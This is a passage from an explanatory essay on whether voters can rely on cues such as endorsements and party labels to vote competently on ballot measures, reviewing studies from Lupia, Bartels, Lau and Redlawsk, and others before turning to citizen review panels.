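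Lupia also had to assume that voters, as buyers of insurance, wanted the opposite of what insurers wanted. This was probably roughly true for most people. But a ban on redlining could raise premiums for drivers in neighbourhoods with few claims, and for some of them the industry's opposition to Proposition 103 may have been a misleading cue. Comparing group averages can't reveal such mistakes, because two groups can both vote 60 percent yes even if some members of each vote against their own interests.

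### Proposition 7: comparing votes with stated preferences

In *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins dealt with that last problem by asking individual voters what they wanted. They studied Proposition 7, a 2008 measure that would have required California's utilities to get half their electricity from renewable sources by 2025. Student volunteers approached every other voter leaving 13 polling places in San Diego. About half agreed to take part, and the volunteers completed 1,002 interviews.

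Interviewers first asked voters whether, in principle, they favoured substantially more renewable power even if it meant higher electricity rates. About eight minutes later, they asked how the voters had voted on Proposition 7. Between these, two factual questions tested whether voters knew about the 50 percent requirement and knew that the measure didn't limit increases in energy bills. A final question was about the cue, the gas and electric companies' position. These companies had paid for most of the nearly $30 million campaign against the measure.

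Among the 717 voters who answered every question needed for the analysis, 35 percent got none of the three knowledge questions right and 2.4 percent got all of them. Overall, 26 percent of voters went against their stated preference, and most of these favoured renewable energy but voted no. Of those who favoured it, 36 percent voted no, whereas only 12.5 percent of those who didn't favour it voted yes. This fits an older theory by the political scientists Shaun Bowler and Todd Donovan that people who find a measure confusing vote no to be safe.

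Surprisingly, knowledge made no statistically significant difference to how people voted. Burnett and colleagues estimated how often supporters of renewable energy would vote yes, given what they knew and holding other characteristics at their averages. The estimate was 65 percent for those who knew nothing, 77 percent for those who knew only the cue and 62 percent for those who knew everything. The corresponding estimates for opponents voting no were 88, 90 and 79 percent. Voters with the cue did about as well as those with the facts, as Lupia would predict, but voters who had neither also did about as well.

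This is weaker evidence against cues than it sounds. Only eight supporters of renewable energy knew everything, so the estimate for that group means very little. The 12-point advantage for supporters who knew only the cue comes from comparing 85 people with 155 who knew nothing, and a raw difference of that size is borderline significant in groups that small. Burnett and colleagues checked whether the estimates' error bars overlapped, which is too strict a test because a difference can be significant even when the bars overlap. Their regression found no significant effect either, but they could easily have missed the effect of a moderately useful cue.

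Treating a no vote from a supporter of renewable energy as a mistake is also a problem, because someone can want more renewable power and think Proposition 7 was a bad way to get it. Among the 16 supporters who knew both facts but not the cue, only 36 percent voted yes. The group is small, but the pattern makes sense if learning that the measure put no limit on bills gave them a reason to oppose it. Burnett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and add that if the measure was bad policy, the supporters who voted yes were the ones who made the mistake.

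As in 1988, the official voter guide left out the most useful cue. Pacific Gas & Electric and Edison each spent more than $13.5 million against Proposition 7, but the guide's opposing arguments, signed by a taxpayers' association and a small-business association, didn't name a single major utility. Nearly all of the money in favor came from Peter Sperling, the billionaire heir to a private university fortune, whose name would not have helped most voters. Burnett and colleagues proposed printing the three largest funders on each side on the ballot itself, with the real source of the money wherever a front group was involved. The lists on California's 2026 ballot named supporters and opponents rather than funders, so a group could pay for a campaign without being listed.

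### Where cues helped in 2008

The same ballot carried Proposition 4, which would have required doctors to notify a parent before performing an abortion on a minor, and Proposition 8, which banned same-sex marriage. Michael Binder used exit polls to ask voters for their views on the issues, and counted a vote as correct if it matched those views. Voters who knew that Planned Parenthood opposed Proposition 4, or that Democrats opposed and Republicans supported Proposition 8, were five percentage points more likely to vote correctly. Among the least politically aware, the gain was just over seven points.

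Binder and colleagues call awareness of these cues the strongest predictor of correct voting in the data. Even if the cue caused the five-point gain, it made the difference for only about one voter in twenty. Most people know what they think about abortion without hearing from Planned Parenthood. The result is also compatible with the null finding on Proposition 7, because a five-point effect would have been far too small for that study to detect.

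Cues appear to have helped more in the February 2008 primary, on four measures that let Native American tribes install more slot machines in exchange for giving the state more revenue. Supporters spent $108 million and opponents over $64 million. Voters who knew that Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger supported the agreements, and who thought he represented people like them, were ten points more likely to vote in line with their own views. Among the least informed voters, those who knew his position were fourteen points more likely to do so. The issue was less familiar, so voters had more to learn from an adviser, and the ten-point result covers only people who believed they shared interests with him.

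In all of these surveys, people picked up the cue for themselves, but one experiment with actual ballot measures assigned it. Before California's 1998 election, Shanto Iyengar, Daniel Lowenstein and Seth Masket recruited Democrats and independents at a farmers' market in Santa Monica and gave some of them a mailer endorsing a list of candidates and positions on ballot measures. The mailer moved independents' voting intentions on the measures by 20 points towards the endorsed positions and Democrats' by five. People were more likely to follow the list when its heading made it look nonpartisan, although the endorsements were the same. So endorsements can cause large changes in how people intend to vote, but the experiment didn't measure whether the independents ended up closer to what they would have wanted with more information.

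### Referendums outside California

Swiss voters face several national ballot measures a year, and parties there issue clear recommendations. Christin, Hug and Sciarini (2002) tested Lupia's idea on a series of these votes in *Interests and information in referendum voting*. According to Binder and colleagues, poorly informed voters who knew the party cue voted more like well-informed voters than poorly informed voters who didn't know it did. The study extends the finding beyond one unusual campaign, but it shares a weakness with Lupia's original study because both are observational.

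Hobolt (2007), in *Taking cues on Europe*, reached a similar conclusion about Norway's 1994 referendum on joining the European Union. Voters could act competently without detailed knowledge of the EU by relying on party endorsements, but only if they knew roughly where the parties stood on Europe. A voter who relies on her party's endorsement but wrongly thinks it favours membership will vote the wrong way.

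Cues are also less useful when the advisers disagree. In Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, a clear majority of the public supported the idea, but the measure failed. John Higley and Ian McAllister blame the political elite's inability to unite behind it. As with Proposition 7, though, people could support the principle without supporting the measure, and some republicans disliked the proposed model, in which parliament would have chosen the president.

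Cues sometimes lead people to vote on a question other than the one on the ballot. In *Taking cues*, De Angelis and colleagues (2020) surveyed Italians three times during the 2016 referendum on constitutional reform and found that more people voted on their opinion of the government than on the reform itself. Disliking a government is some reason to distrust its proposals, but it is a poor guide to rules that will still apply when the other side is in power.

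*The Dynamics of Public Opinion in Direct Democracy Campaigns* (Petitpas and Sciarini, 2025) uses daily survey data to follow voters through the campaigns on two rival California sports-betting measures and two Swiss votes, on a minimum corporate tax and a climate law. Voters generally learned more from the campaigns about their parties' positions and the arguments, and the campaigns brought their votes more into line with both. The amount they learned varied a good deal between measures.

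For the conference paper *Informed or Influenced*, Barbieri (2024) surveyed 1,157 Californians and 1,823 Swiss after the same four votes and asked them to rate three arguments for each measure and three against it. A vote counted as consistent if it matched the balance of the voter's ratings. Knowing facts about the measure didn't make people more consistent, the same result as for Proposition 7 but from larger samples. Knowing a cue made them more consistent when it agreed with their view of the arguments and less consistent when it didn't. That drop in consistency doesn't necessarily count against cues, because a voter should sometimes change her vote on the advice of someone who knows more, even before she has rethought the arguments.

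Consistency has another weakness as a test of competence, because a voter's opinion of the arguments may itself come from her party. In a panel study described in LSE's *Referendum campaigns can end up convincing voters that their preferred party is right* (2017), the political scientists Céline Colombo and Hanspeter Kriesi surveyed 1,000 Swiss citizens at the start of a referendum campaign and again just after the vote. Party positions and policy arguments both influenced how people intended to vote, but during the campaign people also tended to adjust their views of the arguments to match their party's position. In an exit poll, such voters' reasons would match their votes very well, even if they had taken both from their party.

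## Party labels as cues

Knowing what the insurance industry wanted helped Californians vote on car insurance, but not on the rest of the ballot. A party label helps with far more subjects. A voter who knows only that a politician is a Republican can make a decent guess about his views on taxes, abortion, guns and unions.

These guesses work because parties have reason to keep them accurate. A party runs candidates in hundreds of elections under one name, and most voters know little else about most of those candidates. If its politicians took positions at random, the name would be worthless to all of them. Robison (2021), in *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, credits Downs with the idea that party leaders gain from building an informative brand. In Lupia and McCubbins's terms, damage to the brand is a penalty for a party that misleads its own supporters. This penalty does more for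 c than for k, since a party that wants to please its voters can still misjudge what a measure would do.

Many ballot measures have no party label. They often start with a union, a company or a rich individual, and the parties may split over them or take no position. In California, voters see a summary of at most 75 words followed by lists of supporters and opponents, according to Public.Law's *Elections Code section 303*. Neither list may include a political party or anyone representing one, according to Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023). Parties can still publish recommendations elsewhere, but voters have to look for them.

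### Do labels displace content?

In *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen tested whether partisans would follow their party against their own convictions. He recruited 48 liberal students who favoured welfare and 31 conservative students who generally didn't. Each read a fake newspaper report about a state welfare plan. The generous version paid almost $800 a month to a family with one child, plus full medical insurance, food stamps and college tuition. The harsh version paid $250 a month and cut families off for life after 18 months. No real American programme was more generous than the first or harsher than the second. The report said either that 95 percent of House Democrats and 10 percent of House Republicans supported the plan, or the reverse.

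The table shows average support on a scale from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

| Supporters and plan | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, generous plan | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Democrats, harsh plan | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Republicans, generous plan | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Republicans, harsh plan | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Both groups supported whatever their party supported. Changing the party's position changed liberals' support by 2.3 points and conservatives' by 2.8, while changing the plan changed either group's support by less than half a point on average. The students still noticed the plan's content. Conservatives supported the generous plan most when Republicans backed it, and liberals objected less to a Republican plan if it was generous. Calvert's argument that unexpected recommendations carry more information could explain both results.

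In a second experiment, liberals who saw no party positions preferred the generous plan, by 4.75 to 3.31. When Democrats backed the harsh plan and Republicans the generous one, liberals preferred the harsh plan, by 5.00 to 3.20. Conservatives in a third experiment reversed their preference in the same way, even though they saw both plans. They said they had read the report as closely as students who saw no party positions, and they remembered about as many details.

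So people still read the policy when it carried a party label, but a fourth experiment suggested that the label changed how they understood it, including its factual qualities and the moral values at stake. The students mostly denied that party had influenced them. In the first experiment, they rated the details of the proposal at 5.71 out of 7 as a source of their opinion, and the beliefs of the typical Democrat or Republican at 3.25.

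These results are striking, but each number in the table comes from only about nine students, all chosen for their strong views. The reports also quoted politicians arguing for and against the plan, so the students were responding to more than a label. When Cohen removed the quotations and told liberals only that Democrats opposed the generous plan, their support fell from 5.20 to 4.07, which is roughly neutral. A liberal who hears that nearly every House Democrat supports $250 a month might also reasonably suspect that the alternative is worse. In the third experiment, students saw the alternative, which partly addresses this objection.

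In a 2011 study, the political scientist John Bullock also varied both the parties' positions and the content of the policy, and got a more encouraging result. A description of the policy affected people's opinions at least as much as the party cue did. The cue still had an effect, but Ferrari (2026) points out in *Does Informing Partisans About Partisan Bias Reduce Partisan Bias?* that it didn't deter people from considering the policy itself.

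The strong partisanship of Cohen's students and the near-unanimity of the parties probably explain more of the difference between the two studies than a lack of details does, since the students had details down to the dollar.

Later research mostly supports Bullock. Boudreau and MacKenzie used real initiatives in *Informing the Electorate?* (2014) and found that people moved away from their party's position when policy information gave them a good reason to. Chong and Mullinix found in *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues* that details matter most when a policy's ideological direction is otherwise unclear. In their summary for LSE (2019), they report that Democrats backed whichever tax their party backed, sales or income, until they learned that sales taxes are regressive, meaning they take a larger share of poorer people's income.

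Cues also seem to matter less in ordinary news than in most experiments. *The effect of real-news party cues* (Skytte 2025) tested 70 real articles about political proposals, with and without their party cues, on 12,177 Americans. The cues had mostly modest effects. Real articles often contain more policy information and subtler cues than articles written for experiments. A 75-word ballot summary contains much less policy information, so a party mailer that arrives just before an election could well have a larger effect than the cues in these articles did.

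### Who relies on labels

Kam (2005), in *Who Toes the Party Line?*, asked 309 students about a proposed ban on food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill germs in food. The parties had no clear positions on it, so Kam could invent them. All the students saw the same arguments, but some read that Democrats wanted the ban and Republicans opposed it, others read the reverse, and a control group read about unnamed "proponents" and "opponents".

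Kam measured political awareness with four questions about which offices various politicians held. The least aware students followed their party, and their trust in science had no detectable effect on their opinion. For the most aware, the estimated effect of the party cue was close to zero, and those who trusted science were much less likely to want a ban. Lupia criticizes this kind of quiz, but here the scores predicted how students reached an opinion.

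How much people enjoy thinking, which psychologists call need for cognition, made no clear difference. Similarly, in two large experiments reported in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, Tappin and McKay (2026) found that giving people policy information weakened the influence of party cues, but getting them to think harder did not. Effort may not help voters who see only a party label and a vague title, because they have little to think about.

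Cohen, by contrast, found that students who said they knew a lot about welfare followed their party as readily as other students did. This may be because Cohen used students' own ratings of their knowledge and recruited only strong partisans. Kam didn't assign awareness at random, so some other difference between the students could explain Kam's result.

### When a senator breaks with the party

Party labels can also mislead people more when they know a lot about politics. Dancey and Sheagley (2013), in *Heuristics Behaving Badly*, used a 2006 survey to check whether Americans knew how their senators had voted on seven prominent bills. The most politically interested people were the most likely to be right when a senator voted with her party and the most likely to be wrong when she voted against it.

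Suppose a Republican senator votes with her party on 90 bills out of 100. An attentive constituent who knows her party and its positions always guesses that she took the Republican side, so he is right about those 90 bills and wrong about the other ten. His neighbour, who knows none of this, tosses a coin and can expect to be right about 45 of the 90 and five of the ten. The attentive constituent is far more accurate overall, but he does worse than a coin toss on the bills where she broke with her party. Those ten bills matter disproportionately because they distinguish her from any other Republican who might hold the seat.

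A sensible voter would rely less on the party label if their senator was known for voting against the party, and *Heuristics in Context* predicts that people do adjust. But they adjust imperfectly. In *Partisanship and Perceptions of Party-Line Voting in Congress*, Dancey and Sheagley (2018) found that people underestimate how often legislators from their own party vote the party line.

Most voters may lack the skill to use party cues well. In *Political expertise, ecological rationality and party cues*, members of the public did poorly when they used these cues to make political judgements, and state legislators were much more accurate than even the most attentive members of the public. This weakens Lupia's comparison between voters and legislators, since legislators seem to be better at using shortcuts.

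Voters could easily have made the same mistake on Proposition 40. A voter who knew that Newsom was a Democrat, and that Democrats usually favour taxing the rich, would have wrongly guessed that he supported the billionaire tax.

### Information or loyalty

A voter may treat her party's support for a measure as evidence that it is good for her, since the party has presumably studied it and usually wants what she wants. Or she may support it out of loyalty, because she is a Democrat and Democrats are for it. A common explanation for this loyalty, described in *Physiological Responses and Partisan Bias*, is that people find it distressing to disagree with a group they feel attached to.

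Lupia's definition of competence doesn't distinguish between these motives. By that standard, a perfectly loyal partisan votes competently on every measure, because nothing she learns about a measure will change her mind. The standard may be fair if she mainly wants her party to win, but it seems much too lenient if she also cares about her tax bill.

A voter who uses her party's position as information and one who follows it out of loyalty will vote the same way when the party is right. If they learn that the position is poor evidence, the first will probably rely on it less, while the second will probably reject the news or explain it away.

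Robison tested this in three survey experiments with about 5,000 American partisans, who read an article about a proposal either to privatise air traffic control or to change state taxes. Support was about 8 percentage points higher among people who read that their party backed the proposal than among people who read nothing about the parties' positions. The effect was about half as large when the article added that the party had acted after lobbying or donations from groups with a stake in the outcome.

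This is evidence against pure loyalty, but it doesn't fully fit the idea that people use labels as information. Democrats reacted about equally to lobbying by unions and by companies, although they trust unions more than Republicans do and so should have been less bothered by union lobbying. Republicans reacted most strongly to lobbying by companies, which they trust more than Democrats do. People who read about the lobbying also expected nearly as good results from the policy as did people who read only that their party supported it. Robison suggests that people dislike being used by self-interested leaders and will sometimes reject a policy for that reason, even if they expect it to work.

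A fourth experiment, in September 2020, reused the materials from the second and found no significant drop in the party cue's effect. The cue raised support by 12 points on its own and by 10 with the donations mentioned. Across all four experiments, however, the effect fell from about 8 points to 4 when the donations were mentioned.

Ferrari tested a general warning about party cues in an experiment with 798 Americans. Some participants read that their party in Congress, like the other party, sometimes supports policies that many of its own voters would reject if they thought carefully. All participants then gave opinions on policies ranging from the minimum wage to electronic filing in government offices.

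Without the warning, a cue that Republicans supported a policy and Democrats opposed it raised Republican voters' support by 30 points and lowered Democratic voters' support by 20. The warning reduced the effect on Republicans by 13.8 points and the effect on Democrats by 6, though the 6-point change could be due to chance. When the cue said that Democrats supported the policy and Republicans opposed it, the warning made no detectable difference to either group. Ferrari has no firm explanation for this. Democratic voters already supported the policies 85 percent of the time, which left little room for their own party's cue to raise their support, but that doesn't explain the result for Republicans.

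Even a warning that worked every time might not improve anyone's vote. It doesn't identify the bad endorsements, so it may also make people distrust good ones, and too much distrust had already hurt some of Boudreau's students.

Giving people policy information may not fully reveal why they follow party labels. Someone who uses a label in place of facts should need it less once she has the facts, and Tappin and McKay's results fit this. But NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), an account of their study, notes that some people may search policy details for clues about what their group would want. A loyal Democrat could turn against sales taxes on learning that they are regressive, simply because Democrats oppose regressive taxes.

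Measuring effort has a similar problem. Ferrari cites research by Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues in which partisans thought harder when their party took an unusual position, and interprets this as a sign that they were trying to justify the position. But voters who use the label as information would also have reason to think harder when their party does something unusual.

A more decisive experiment would tell people what a policy would do, check that they believed it, and then vary only which party supported it. If the label still changed their opinions, beliefs about the policy's effects couldn't be the reason. Researchers could also test whether people would give up money out of party loyalty. They could pay people for correct answers and let them choose between a well-informed adviser from the other party and a badly informed one from their own, with both advisers earning money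 when the person answers correctly. Anyone who wanted information should choose the adviser from the other party.

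## How poorly informed voters are misled by shortcuts

Most American voters know which party they prefer, but far fewer know what the anti-tax organisation Americans for Prosperity wants, although it is one of the most active interest groups in American elections. Defenders of shortcuts have usually assumed that such ignorance is harmless, because a voter who can't tell which side a group is on will ignore its endorsement and vote as she would have anyway.

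### Assuming that unfamiliar groups agree

Broockman, Kaufman and Lenz (2024), in *Heuristic Projection*, found that people often don't ignore interest groups whose political leanings they don't know. In October 2017 they asked 3,178 Americans how liberal or conservative various interest groups were. Each person rated two groups, chosen at random from the 45 with the highest campaign receipts in 2016. About 40 percent of the answers were "don't know", and another 15 percent were the midpoint of the scale. Respondents called liberal groups liberal only about 10 percentage points more often than they called conservative groups liberal.

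The answers also depended on the respondent's own ideology. Rating the same 45 groups, liberals most often called them liberal, moderates called them moderate and conservatives called them conservative. Liberals were more likely to call a conservative group liberal or moderate than to call it conservative, and conservatives made the equivalent mistake about liberal groups. Psychologists have long known that people tend to assume others share their views, a tendency called the false consensus effect. Broockman and colleagues call the political version heuristic projection.

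To see whether projection affects how people judge politicians, they ran two more surveys, with 3,958 people in February 2018 and 3,892 in March 2020. Respondents first said how they would have voted on eight or nine real bills, and were then shown the name and party of their representative in Congress. A quarter of the 2018 sample and everyone in 2020 also saw a score out of 100 that a real interest group had given the representative. Respondents then guessed how the representative had voted on the same bills.

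People who saw no score guessed right 68 percent of the time, as they would if they knew 36 percent of the votes and tossed a coin for the rest. Seeing a score from a group concerned with the bill lowered accuracy by 0.3 points in 2018, which is indistinguishable from no effect, and raised it by 1.7 points in 2020. Nearly all of the 2020 gain came from the scores of one group, the Human Rights Campaign, which works for LGBT rights. Even respondents who answered all four political knowledge questions correctly gained at most 3.6 points, and that could be due to chance.

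The party label on the screen may account for some of this. Once a voter knows that her representative is a Republican, a high score from a conservative group doesn't tell her much more. But respondents were still wrong about nearly a third of the votes, so a cue they understood could still have helped a good deal.

The scores still changed people's opinions. In 2018, respondents who saw a high score instead of a low one thought that their representative agreed with them on 0.36 more bills, as if about one person in three had changed their mind about one bill. The 2020 survey closely replicated this result. In that survey, a high score also raised support for the representative by 0.15 standard deviations, about a seventh of the gap between Democrats and Republicans. This effect did not detectably depend on whether the score implied that the representative had voted as the respondent wanted.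 High scores from groups on the opposite side of an issue also raised support.

Besides the false consensus effect, there is another possible explanation. People may see 95 out of 100 as a good score whoever awards it, like their representative more because of it, and then assume that the representative agrees with them. The first survey is better evidence of projection, because it didn't involve any politicians. Under either explanation, the voter treats an opponent's approval as a recommendation. If the opponent is well informed, she would do better to ignore the endorsement and choose at random.

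Outside a survey, the assumption may be more sensible. Groups tend to send their endorsements to people they expect to persuade, and voters look up groups they already trust. An endorsement that reaches a voter may well come from her own side, a connection that a survey removes by picking groups at random. Broockman and colleagues leave open how often the mistake happens in real elections, where opposing campaigns may correct it. They also studied representatives, not ballot measures. The mistake is probably at least as likely with ballot measures, because they usually lack even a party label to help voters work out where an unfamiliar group stands.

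The political scientists Kevin Arceneaux and Robin Kolodny found more encouraging results in a field experiment published in 2009. In 2006, a well-known liberal group endorsed the Democratic candidates in two close races for the Pennsylvania statehouse. Its canvassers approached the group's core supporters and Republicans who seemed likely to agree with it on the issues. These Republicans treated the endorsement as a reason to vote against the candidate, and the campaign helped some of those who knew little about politics do the same. Broockman and colleagues accept that people can interpret an endorsement correctly once someone tells them about the group, and they cite other experiments in which this happened.

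So projection isn't inevitable. But it isn't clear that the Pennsylvania Republicans voted more competently as a result. The group had picked these voters because they seemed to share its views, so some of them may have rejected a candidate whose policies they would have liked.

### Shortcuts in the hands of experts and novices

A voter can know exactly where an endorser stands and still make poor use of the endorsement. *Advantages and Disadvantages of Cognitive Heuristics in Political Decision Making* (Lau and Redlawsk, 2001) reports four experiments on how 657 people used shortcuts in a mock presidential campaign. Participants were aged 18 to 84, and none were in college at the time.

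Participants registered as Democrats or Republicans and voted in a primary and then a general election between invented candidates. Labels such as "Walker's stand on defense spending" scrolled down a computer screen, six at a time, and participants clicked on the ones they wanted to read. The labels kept moving while they read, so opening one item meant missing others. The primary campaign typically lasted 22 minutes and the general election campaign 12, and both included twenty-second commercials that took over the screen.

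Lau and Redlawsk recorded every click participants made and counted five kinds of information as shortcuts: party, ideology, endorsements, polls and the candidate's appearance. At least 93 percent of participants opened two or more items of each kind. People of all sorts therefore looked at cues, but they didn't necessarily prefer them, because clicking at random would have produced a similar mix.

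Lau and Redlawsk judged whether each vote was what they call correct, their equivalent of competent. Before the campaign, participants filled in a questionnaire about their party, their views and the groups they liked. If a participant then looked up two or more candidates' positions on crime, for example, Lau and Redlawsk assumed that crime mattered to her. They scored every candidate from −1 (worst for her) to +1 (best) on crime and on everything else that mattered to her, then averaged each candidate's scores. A vote for the candidate with the highest average counted as correct.

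Heavy use of shortcuts raised the chance of a correct vote in the primary by about 20 percentage points among politically sophisticated participants, but lowered it by almost 21 points among unsophisticated ones. Shortcuts therefore seem to have hurt the people who most needed a substitute for knowledge. Among participants who rarely used shortcuts, sophistication made little difference to the chance of a correct vote.

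The evidence that shortcuts hurt unsophisticated voters is weaker than the evidence that shortcuts help sophisticated voters more than unsophisticated ones. Lau and Redlawsk's key statistical test compared the two groups, and the difference between them could be that large even if shortcuts did unsophisticated voters little harm. They also didn't assign anyone to use shortcuts, so participants who clicked on many endorsements may have done so because they were already struggling to choose.

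The measure of shortcut use included looking up candidates' parties, which is useless in a primary once a voter has found the candidates from her own party. Some unsophisticated participants may therefore have spent their limited time on a cue that couldn't help them. This can't be the whole explanation, because Lau and Redlawsk report the same pattern in the general election. Their measure of correctness should also have favoured people who relied on cues. If a participant compared candidates' endorsements, for example, those endorsements became part of the standard for judging her vote.

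The party shortcut could also mislead sophisticated voters. Using it raised their chance of a correct vote from about 55 to 81 percent when the other party's candidate held a typical set of positions, but lowered that chance from 77 to 58 percent when the candidate mixed very liberal and very conservative positions. Party labels similarly misled attentive constituents about senators who voted against their party.

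Bower-Bir and D'Amico (2013), in *A Tool for All People, but Not All Occasions*, dispute the main result. A Democrat who follows the rule "vote for the Democrat" needs to know only her own party and the candidates' parties, and they argue that knowing more can't help her apply it better. Using surveys from the 1996 to 2008 presidential elections, they found that knowledge didn't change how well the party and candidate-image shortcuts worked. The party shortcut worked better when the candidates were further apart ideologically.

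The argument is convincing for party labels in a presidential election, but less so for endorsements, where the voter has to know what the endorser wants. Their test is also flawed, because it counts someone as having used the party shortcut only if she voted for her own party's candidate, and their measure of a correct vote gives credit for that same choice. The two measures therefore partly capture the same thing, for experts and novices alike, which could hide a difference in skill. They do allow that well-informed people may be better at choosing which shortcut to use, which could explain part of what Lau and Redlawsk saw.

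Better information can remove the advantage of sophisticated voters. Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues (2001), in *The Political Environment and Citizen Competence*, asked people about competing goals for healthcare reform. Without guidance, most people asked for nearly everything, and educated people were better at recognising that some goals conflicted. A general reminder about trade-offs and encouragement to take the task seriously helped only when combined. When the researchers spelled out the conflicts and the available options, most people made trade-offs, and education and sophistication no longer made a difference. Kuklinski and colleagues note that endorsements, though useful, don't normally provide this kind of information about the policy itself.

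### Why mistakes may not cancel out

Individual mistakes might not matter if they balanced out in the final count. In *The Rational Public*, political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argued that collective public opinion is much more stable and sensible than most individuals' opinions, because random errors in opposite directions cancel.

Suppose 11 million people vote on a measure. Ten percent understand it and favour it by 60 to 40, and the rest vote by coin toss. The measure should get 51 percent and win by about 220,000 votes. The coin tosses would typically change that margin by only about 3,000 votes, so the informed tenth decides the result almost as surely as if nobody else had voted.

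Now suppose the other 90 percent vote 52 to 48 against. The measure gets 49.2 percent and loses. It would have lost even if their yes vote had been just over one point below 50 percent. The result depends much more on whether uninformed voters make the same mistake than on how many of them there are.

In *The Irrational Electorate*, Bartels makes the same criticism of a mathematical argument by the eighteenth-century theorist Condorcet. If each of 10,000 people has an independent 51 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. But if all 10,000 follow one adviser who is right 70 percent of the time, the majority is also right 70 percent of the time, and adding voters doesn't help. Cues make voters' choices less independent even when they improve each choice.

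Voters share many such influences. Bartels cites research by the psychologist Alexander Todorov and colleagues in which people saw photographs of candidates, sometimes for a tenth of a second, and rated how competent they looked. The ratings predicted election results better than chance, and a later study found that looking competent helped most among less informed voters. These voters all saw the same faces, so errors based on appearance would tend to favour the same candidate.

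Mistakes on ballot measures can also favour one side. Published percentages from the exit poll on Proposition 7 imply that about 57 percent of respondents favoured more renewable energy in principle, but only about 42 percent voted for the measure. If many supporters of renewable energy voted no out of confusion, their mistakes reduced the yes vote, and too few opponents mistakenly voted yes to offset them.

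### Simulating an informed electorate

Bartels's *Uninformed Votes* (1996) tested whether voters' errors cancel out in real elections by estimating how Americans would have voted if they had all been well informed. It used surveys from the six presidential elections between 1972 and 1992 to compare well-informed and badly informed people with similar social and demographic characteristics. If 60 percent of well-informed voters of a certain age, religion and income chose the Democrat, but only 50 percent of similar uninformed voters did, the method would give each uninformed voter a 60 percent chance of voting Democratic once informed.

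A statistical model does this for many characteristics at once. In simplified form, the probability of voting for one party's candidate is

Φ(I × a + (1 − I) × b),

where I is the person's level of information, from 0 to 1, and Φ converts a score into a probability. The scores a and b describe how people with the same characteristics vote when they are fully informed and completely uninformed. The researcher estimates both from the survey, then sets I to 1 for everyone and recalculates the result.

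On average, a voter's actual probability of voting for a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from the simulated probability for the same voter if fully informed. Bartels later described actual votes as about halfway between fully informed choices and coin flips. Many of these differences cancelled out, but election results still differed from the simulated ones by an average of three points. Incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have with an informed electorate, and Democrats almost two points better. Bartels found strong evidence of a gap between actual and informed voting in four of the six elections, those from 1980 to 1992.

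Lau and Redlawsk sound more optimistic about the same elections. They found that about 70 percent of voters chose correctly, which Bartels says left them "pleasantly surprised". But voters choosing at random between two candidates would be correct half the time, so 70 percent is only two fifths of the way from chance to every voter choosing correctly. The two studies' measures aren't equivalent, but their results are closer than the difference in tone suggests.

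Scott Althaus (1998) applied a similar method to opinions on policy, using surveys from 1988 and 1992. An informed public would have been more progressive on some issues and more conservative on others. Part of the reason is that well-informed people are more likely to be affluent, older, white and male. They also give opinions more often, and their opinions fit their general outlook better, so surveys give too much weight to what these groups want.

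This distortion can occur without anyone being deceived. Suppose a measure would benefit renters, who make up 55 percent of voters, and hurt homeowners, who make up the rest. If 40 percent of renters and 80 percent of homeowners understand it, and everyone else tosses a coin, 70 percent of renters and 10 percent of homeowners vote yes. The measure gets 43 percent of the vote, although a majority would gain from it, because renters make more random mistakes than homeowners.

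### Are informed people the right comparison?

These simulations assume that uninformed people would vote like similar informed people if they knew more, but this may be wrong. Someone who follows politics may be more trusting, more ambitious or more ideological than a neighbour of the same age, income and religion, and those traits could affect both knowledge and votes. The simulation would then count the effect of those traits as an effect of information.

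Comparing only people who also share a party and a set of policy views can conceal some of the effect of information, because information may affect those too. If a voter supports a party only because she has misunderstood what it stands for, holding her party constant hides the mistake. Bartels makes this criticism of Lau and Redlawsk's 70 percent figure, because they take people's parties, policy positions and opinions of the candidates' performance as given. But controlling for too little can exaggerate the effect of information, and survey data alone can't show how much to control for.

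Experiments avoid this problem because they assign information at random. The healthcare experiment shows that the right information can change people's choices and even eliminate the gap between more and less educated people. It supports the assumption that knowledge itself matters, but it can't confirm the three-point gap in presidential elections.

Bartels also gives a reason to doubt using the best-informed respondents as the standard. In 1988, a majority of strong Democrats said that inflation had got worse under President Reagan, although it had fallen from 13.5 to 4.1 percent. He says such partisan errors are often most common among people who know a lot about politics. A simulation that makes everyone resemble the best-informed respondents could therefore spread their misconceptions as well as their knowledge. It may also miss mistakes that nearly everyone makes, because even those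 respondents are far from fully informed.

The three-point estimate could therefore be too high or too low. The broader claim that voters' errors don't fully cancel is better supported. Full cancellation requires mistakes to balance almost exactly, and there is little reason to expect this when voters see the same advertisements and some groups know much more than others.

### Which condition fails

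Projection violates Lupia and McCubbins's requirement that voters judge an adviser's interests correctly. In Lau and Redlawsk's campaign, participants had already said which groups they liked, and the endorsements were clear, but participants seem to have had trouble deciding which cues to read and how much weight to give them. The formal model leaves out this step because its voter hears one adviser on one question.

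The model also describes one voter at a time, so it doesn't address whether voters make the same mistakes. Even if most voters judge their advisers well, the electorate can still choose wrongly if the others err in the same direction and the vote is close. None of these studies tested whether voters can judge how much an adviser knows. In Broockman and colleagues' surveys, the interest groups knew how the representatives had voted, and respondents misjudged what the groups wanted.

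## Citizen panels that review ballot measures

Bartels had to estimate statistically how an informed electorate would vote. A more direct method is to pick ordinary voters at random, pay them to study a measure for several days and ask what they think of it. Oregon first did this in 2010 with its Citizens' Initiative Review (CIR), and it printed the panels' conclusions in the pamphlet it mails to every registered voter.

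Much of the idea comes from the communication scholar John Gastil. *Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues* (Gastil 2014) argues that people who vote with little information should at least be able to follow well-informed people similar to them, and calls this a deliberative cue. Gastil's first version, in a 2000 book, was for candidate elections. Citizen panels would vote on bills, and the ballot would show how often each candidate had voted, or promised to vote, the same way as the panels. The reformer Ned Crosby, who had developed citizens' juries in the 1970s, wanted to use panels for ballot measures too. State legislators were easier to persuade of this use, since they often feel that initiatives take away their control over budgets and laws.

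### Five days on one measure

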